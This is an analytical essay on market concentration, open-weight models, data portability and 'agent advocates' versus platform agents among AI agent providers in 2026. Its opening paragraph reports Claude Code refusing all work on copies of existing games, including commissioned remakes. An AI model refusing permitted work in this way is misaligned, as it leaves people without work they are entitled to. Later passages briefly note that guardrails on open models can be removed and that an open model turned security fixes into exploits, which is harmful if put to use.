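A provider can also change what the model agrees to do without changing the price or the login. In autumn 2026, developers reported that Claude Code had begun refusing to work on copies of existing games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports their complaint that the refusals amount to a blanket rule against "games", with no exception for work a client has commissioned. Anthropic may have good reason to be careful, because many such copies infringe copyright. But a developer with permission to remake a game and a deadline to meet would have to finish it by hand or with another company's agent.

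## Models people can run themselves, and moving between providers

A developer whose coding agent refuses a job can usually give the job to another company's agent the same afternoon. In late 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, all offer agents built on their own models. Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download. So no single firm controls the infrastructure of personal agents. But most users rely on one firm at a time, and that firm controls much of what their agent needs.

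### How users divide

*Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a summary by the marketing firm Momentic, compares estimated visits to the websites of seven chatbots.

| Chatbot | Share of visits, February 2025 | Share of visits, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| The other four | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and two equal firms score 5,000. The score for the seven chatbots fell from about 6,040 to about 3,970 in twenty months, roughly what two and a half equal firms would score. That is a big drop, but any market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

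Web visits leave out phone apps and the assistant inside Meta's own apps. Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, tries to count people instead, and The American Bazaar reports its estimated shares of users for the end of May 2026 as 46 per cent for ChatGPT, 27.7 for Gemini, 10.3 for Claude and less than 5 for Meta. Meta does better in surveys of Americans. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of adults ever use Meta AI, against 44 per cent for ChatGPT. All these figures except Momentic's predate the Muse agent. Even so, Meta is a challenger in this market, and a user who dislikes its terms has larger rivals to turn to.

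Few people regularly use more than one chatbot. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86 per cent of American users of chatbot apps regularly used only one in the second quarter of 2026, while 11 per cent used two and 3 per cent used more. It counted regular use as opening the app at least five times in a month. According to The Decoder, about a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly web users also use Gemini in the same week. In 2025 a16z, an investment firm, put the share who visited a rival at under a tenth for most of the year.

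People who try a rival chatbot do not usually use their old one less. Apptopia looked at four groups of people who downloaded a second chatbot, and three of the groups then spent more time with their old one. The fourth group, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT.

The minority with two agents gives the rest some protection against price rises, because a provider that charges everyone the same price can't raise it only for people with no alternative. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month for an agent that costs $8 to run, and 14 of them would move to their other agent as soon as the price rose. The provider makes a monthly profit of $1,200. At $21 it would keep 86 customers and make $1,118, so a small increase would reduce its profit. At $25 it would make $1,462 from the same 86 customers, so a large increase would be deterred only if enough of them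 also left.

### Who owns the chips

A user who changes agents may still depend on the same data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. So someone who switches from Gemini to Claude may still be using Google's computers, and Google may still earn money from their use.

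This is still some way from a single owner. Several of the five compete to rent out chips, and so does SpaceX, whose customers include Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although their share may grow. The rest has many other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, but some of it could run models that no leading lab controls.

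### What a download removes

Most models that people can run themselves are open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on hardware its maker doesn't control.

Suppose the woman with the phone bill downloads Meta's Muse Glimmer and connects it to OpenClaw. Meta can no longer raise the price, switch her to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation, or retire the one she likes, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

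She also loses the benefits of the update channel. When criminals find a new way to trick her copy, she has to install the fix herself, and no Sentinel will check the copy's emails unless she sets one up.

A downloaded model is still covered by its licence, but the licence may place few restrictions on the user. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Glimmer comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and that the owner can't revoke at will. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, a developer's note on the release, calls this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The licences for Llama, Meta's earlier family of open models, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and banned a list of uses. Some newer open models also carry restrictions,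 and Epoch AI includes Google's Gemma 4 among them.

For someone who runs her own model, the most lasting dependence is on whoever trains the next one. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but withheld those of Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, which it introduced in April 2026. *Life After Llama* (2026) reports concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. Their copies worked as well as before, but they could not count on a successor they could run themselves.

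Four months later Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the larger model as built for coding and agents. Meta has thus returned to open releases, as Zuckerberg promised, but Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company had just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary.

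When one company stops publishing open models, others can fill the gap. Chinese companies make many of the best ones, but they also have to satisfy governments and shareholders. Some may also depend on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The American government has vowed to stop Chinese companies from doing this to American models, while Zuckerberg defends the practice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. If the crackdown works, users of open models may have to wait longer for each improvement.

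### How far behind open models are

Between January and late May 2026, the best open models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general capability index. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It was larger for computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the top open model matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

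The lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Models may do better on public questions because their training data included similar material. A personal agent's work is more like a private test because it uses unpublished material, such as the woman's phone bill, so eight months may be a better guess for her than four.

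An eight-month gap may not matter for much everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The gap matters more when the other side has a better agent, as the results for weaker agents in Project Deal showed.

All this concerns the largest open models, which most people can't run. A heavily compressed model needs about half a byte of memory per parameter. At that rate, Muse Glimmer takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card. Muse Spark Open takes up about 408 gigabytes, and Meta recommends Apple's most powerful desktop computers for it. GLM 5.3 is too large even for one of NVIDIA's workstations, so NVIDIA's *DGX Station* page explains how to split it across two. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that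 models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. On that evidence, a user who runs everything at home is up to a year behind.

### What a home model costs

The comparison below spreads the price of a computer over three years and adds electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The smaller computer draws 200 watts for six hours a day, and the larger draws 300 watts 24 hours a day. The hardware prices are rounded guesses.

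| Way to run an agent | Hardware per month | Electricity per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, free version | None | None | $0 |
| Muse subscription | None | None | $20 or $100 |
| Muse Glimmer on a computer she already owns | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| Muse Glimmer on a new $1,800 computer | $50 | $6 | $56 |
| Muse Spark Open on a new $12,000 computer | $333 | $39 | $372 |

On price alone, the $20 subscription is the better choice for someone who would have to buy the computer. The large machine makes sense only for heavy use. It would save money for the OpenClaw user whose agent cost $888 a month with Claude Opus 5.5, but not if he switched to Haiku 5.5 at about $158.

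Even so, a home model can improve the terms a user gets without her ever running it, because it is her outside option, u0, in the bargaining formula. As before, suppose the provider's agent is worth 100 a month to her and costs 20 to serve. The home model is slower and up to a year behind, so suppose it is worth 80. Then u0 is 80 minus its monthly running costs.

| Her alternative | u0 | Price by Nash's formula | Her gain | Highest price she would accept |
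|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| She would have to buy a computer | 80 − 56 = 24 | 48 | 52 | 76 |
| She already owns the computer | 80 − 6 = 74 | 23 | 77 | 26 |

Her threat to leave is stronger if she already owns the computer, because its price no longer affects that decision. Buying one just to have the threat would be a mistake, because it would raise her gain from 52 to 77 but cost her 50 a month. An alternative worth 24 would not improve her deal if she had to stop bargaining to use it.

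The last column is the most relevant to a subscription with a posted price. Muse is free or $20 a month, so home models give Meta little reason to charge less today, but they limit how much more it could charge later. A user with a suitable computer would leave at a little over $26 a month, while one without would stay until the price reached nearly three times that.

A simpler alternative for most people is to rent an open model from a company that runs it for them. The big cloud companies all host open models, and smaller firms do too. If one host raises its price, the user can move to another and keep the same model. This gives her most of the protection of downloading the model without needing a computer powerful enough to run it, and hosts selling the same model have to compete on price. But she has to trust the host with her data, and few hosts offer an agent as easy to use as Muse.

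### Taking the memory along

A user who changes models may still lose the information her old agent had gathered about her, such as that she never flies before nine or which of her two bank accounts pays the rent. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar expect this to make a general-purpose agent even harder to leave than a website, because the agent may have gathered the information over years.

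Suppose a new agent is worth $20 less to her than the old one in the first month, $15 less in the second, $10 less in the third and $5 less in the fourth, after which it has caught up. Moving then costs her $50 in all. If the two agents are otherwise equal, her old provider can charge about $4 a month more than its rival for a year before she would gain by leaving. If she could take half of the memory with her, that difference would fall to about $2. On these assumptions, memory gives her only a modest reason to stay, but an agent that handles a family's medical appointments or a small firm's accounts could be much harder to replace.

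Providers already let users move part of what their assistants have stored about them. ChatGPT's users can download their conversations. Anthropic lets people export Claude's memories about them and bring in notes from another assistant, and Google has added an import tool to Gemini. Users often ask the old assistant to write down everything it has stored about them, then paste the answer into the new one. This takes a few minutes, but they can't easily tell what is missing. The market leader has the least reason to offer good exports, since imports help smaller providers most. An agent program that keeps its notes in files on the user's own computer, as OpenClaw does, avoids the problem because the user already has the notes.

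Common protocols help people keep using the same tools when they switch providers. A new agent that supports the Model Context Protocol, for example, can use the same calendar or accounting program as the old one. The user still has to grant the permissions again, and the protocol doesn't transfer what the old agent had learned.

European data-protection law gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a common machine-readable format, and to have the company send it directly to another company where technically feasible. Britain has kept the same rule. European regulators interpret it to include records of what someone did on a service, but not the conclusions the company drew from them. A user's conversations and bookings would qualify, but a note that she gives in quickly when a seller sounds annoyed might not. She can request a copy of that note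 under a separate right of access, in whatever readable form the company chooses, though the format matters less now that AI models can read almost any of them.

The United States has no broad federal privacy law, though some states, including California, have their own. Kapoor and his colleagues want governments to apply portability rules to agents before most people have years of records with one company. This seems to be among their least demanding proposals, because companies would only have to hand over information they already hold.

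### Advocates and platform agents

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar distinguish intermediaries by whom they act for, whose interests they serve, and how far they decide what the two sides can do. A lawyer, for example, represents one client, while a matchmaker goes back and forth between two people and may care mostly about the fee. The three authors expect companies by default to build "platform agents", which resemble a self-interested matchmaker who also writes the rules. They would prefer "agent advocates", which act only for the user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

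Muse falls somewhere between these two extremes. It will argue with a telecom company on the user's behalf, but it runs on Meta's computers, and Meta has partnerships with some of the shops Muse deals with.

To move agents towards the advocate's end, Kapoor and colleagues ask for three things:

- Computing power and capable models that people can use without depending on a platform company, including models built with public money.
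- Open standards, so that agents from different makers can deal with each other, carry credentials that show who is responsible for them, and settle transactions through clearinghouses that watch for fraud and collusion.
- Rules that stop platforms from blocking users' agents, perhaps with a duty to provide an interface for authorised ones.

The rule against blocking would have the most immediate effect. It would stop Amazon from blocking Perplexity's shopping agent by technical means, which the Ninth Circuit's ruling did not do. The rule would have to let shops block agents that overload their sites or commit fraud, and companies would argue over these exceptions.

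The clearinghouses are a riskier idea, because they might become the new platforms. Kapoor and colleagues respond that each would do only one job. But Amazon began as a bookshop and later added its marketplace, warehouses and advertising, so somebody would have to stop the clearinghouses from expanding in the same way.

### Objections to the proposal

Kapoor and colleagues list the objections to their own plan fairly. One is that agents may never become reliable enough for platform agents to be a danger. That doubt was reasonable when they wrote in 2025, but millions of people now use agents to buy, book and negotiate.

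Another objection is that people may prefer platform agents because big companies have more data, engineers and security staff. The reply is that even some harm from platform agents justifies promoting advocates. That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone would use advocates. Most people use a single chatbot, and Meta gives its agent away. An advocate that costs $56 a month to run at home will appeal mainly to enthusiasts, so the proposal depends on someone offering a hosted one that is nearly as cheap and convenient as a platform agent.

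The objection about institutions is harder to answer. A company that builds loyal agents now has the same reasons as any other to put profit ahead of loyalty later. Kapoor and colleagues reply by pointing back to their three measures, and this reply is better than it first looks. Open weights and portable records let users move to another company if theirs changes course, though they can't keep a company loyal. When Meta closed its next model, developers who relied on Llama had trouble, but they could move to a Chinese open model without starting from nothing.

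Kapoor and colleagues also answer that, given good enough models, user-centred companies can weaken the platforms on their own. But if that were so, these companies would not need the rules against blocking that Kapoor and colleagues request. Perplexity needed an appeals court to keep its access to Amazon's store, and rival assistants needed regulators' help to operate on WhatsApp. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has fully solved the problem of making an agent loyal to its user. Even an open model on the user's own computer may favour certain sellers because of how it was trained, although outside researchers can inspect it for this.

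### Public computing power

The most expensive part of the proposal is for democracies to build their own models and computing power. Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough guess at the number of chips needed to serve users. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Roughly half of its computing power that year served about a billion users, or one chip for every 1,150 people. At that rate, a public service for 10 million people would need about 8,700 chips. If agents use ten times as much computing as chatbots, it would need 87,000, or about 5 per cent of what OpenAI had.

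A rich country could afford a public AI service, which could run existing open models instead of training its own. Training models that keep up with the leading ones would cost far more, and the work would never end because the leading models keep improving. A government might get better value by paying for access to open models and leaving private labs to compete to build the best ones.

Public computing power also makes people depend on a government instead of a company. Kapoor and colleagues hope it would guard against political as well as corporate control, which is optimistic if the government owns the machines. A person in a dispute with the tax office might reasonably prefer an agent that the state cannot switch off. The service would be safer as one option among several, for example if the government gave people vouchers to spend with any host.

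### Models that nobody can recall

Meta can't take Muse Glimmer away from someone who has downloaded it, which protects fraudsters as well as subscribers Meta dislikes. Open models often come with guardrails, which are safety limits on what they will help with, but users can remove them (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks on a web browser before the browser's users had received the update.

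Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the agents they propose, called advocates, could embolden malicious people. They answer that advocates are meant to address the harms of platform agents and, with proper safeguards, would be a "pareto improvement" on the default, meaning some people gain and nobody loses. That claim is too strong, because if a fraudster uses an advocate to empty someone's bank account, that person is worse off even if a million others get cheaper phone bills.

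A better argument for open models is that defenders need them too. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, who is no admirer of Zuckerberg, told the Inquirer that shared access helps to protect voting systems and benefits offices from AI-assisted attacks. If open models are six or seven months behind the best closed ones in computer security, defenders with access to the closed models also have about that long to find and fix weaknesses before every criminal has the same tools. But a fix protects only people who have installed it, and many hospitals and small firms take months to do so.

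The balance probably differs between models. A 30-billion-parameter model that sorts invoices and negotiates phone bills gives users a real alternative and adds little to what criminals can already get. A model near the frontier in computer security or biology could do much more harm, and few households could run it. The developer of such a model could license the weights to several competing hosts without publishing them. Users could then change hosts and keep the same model, and each host could cut off people who misused it. Users would still depend on the developer, which could set the licence fee for every host and refuse to renew licences.
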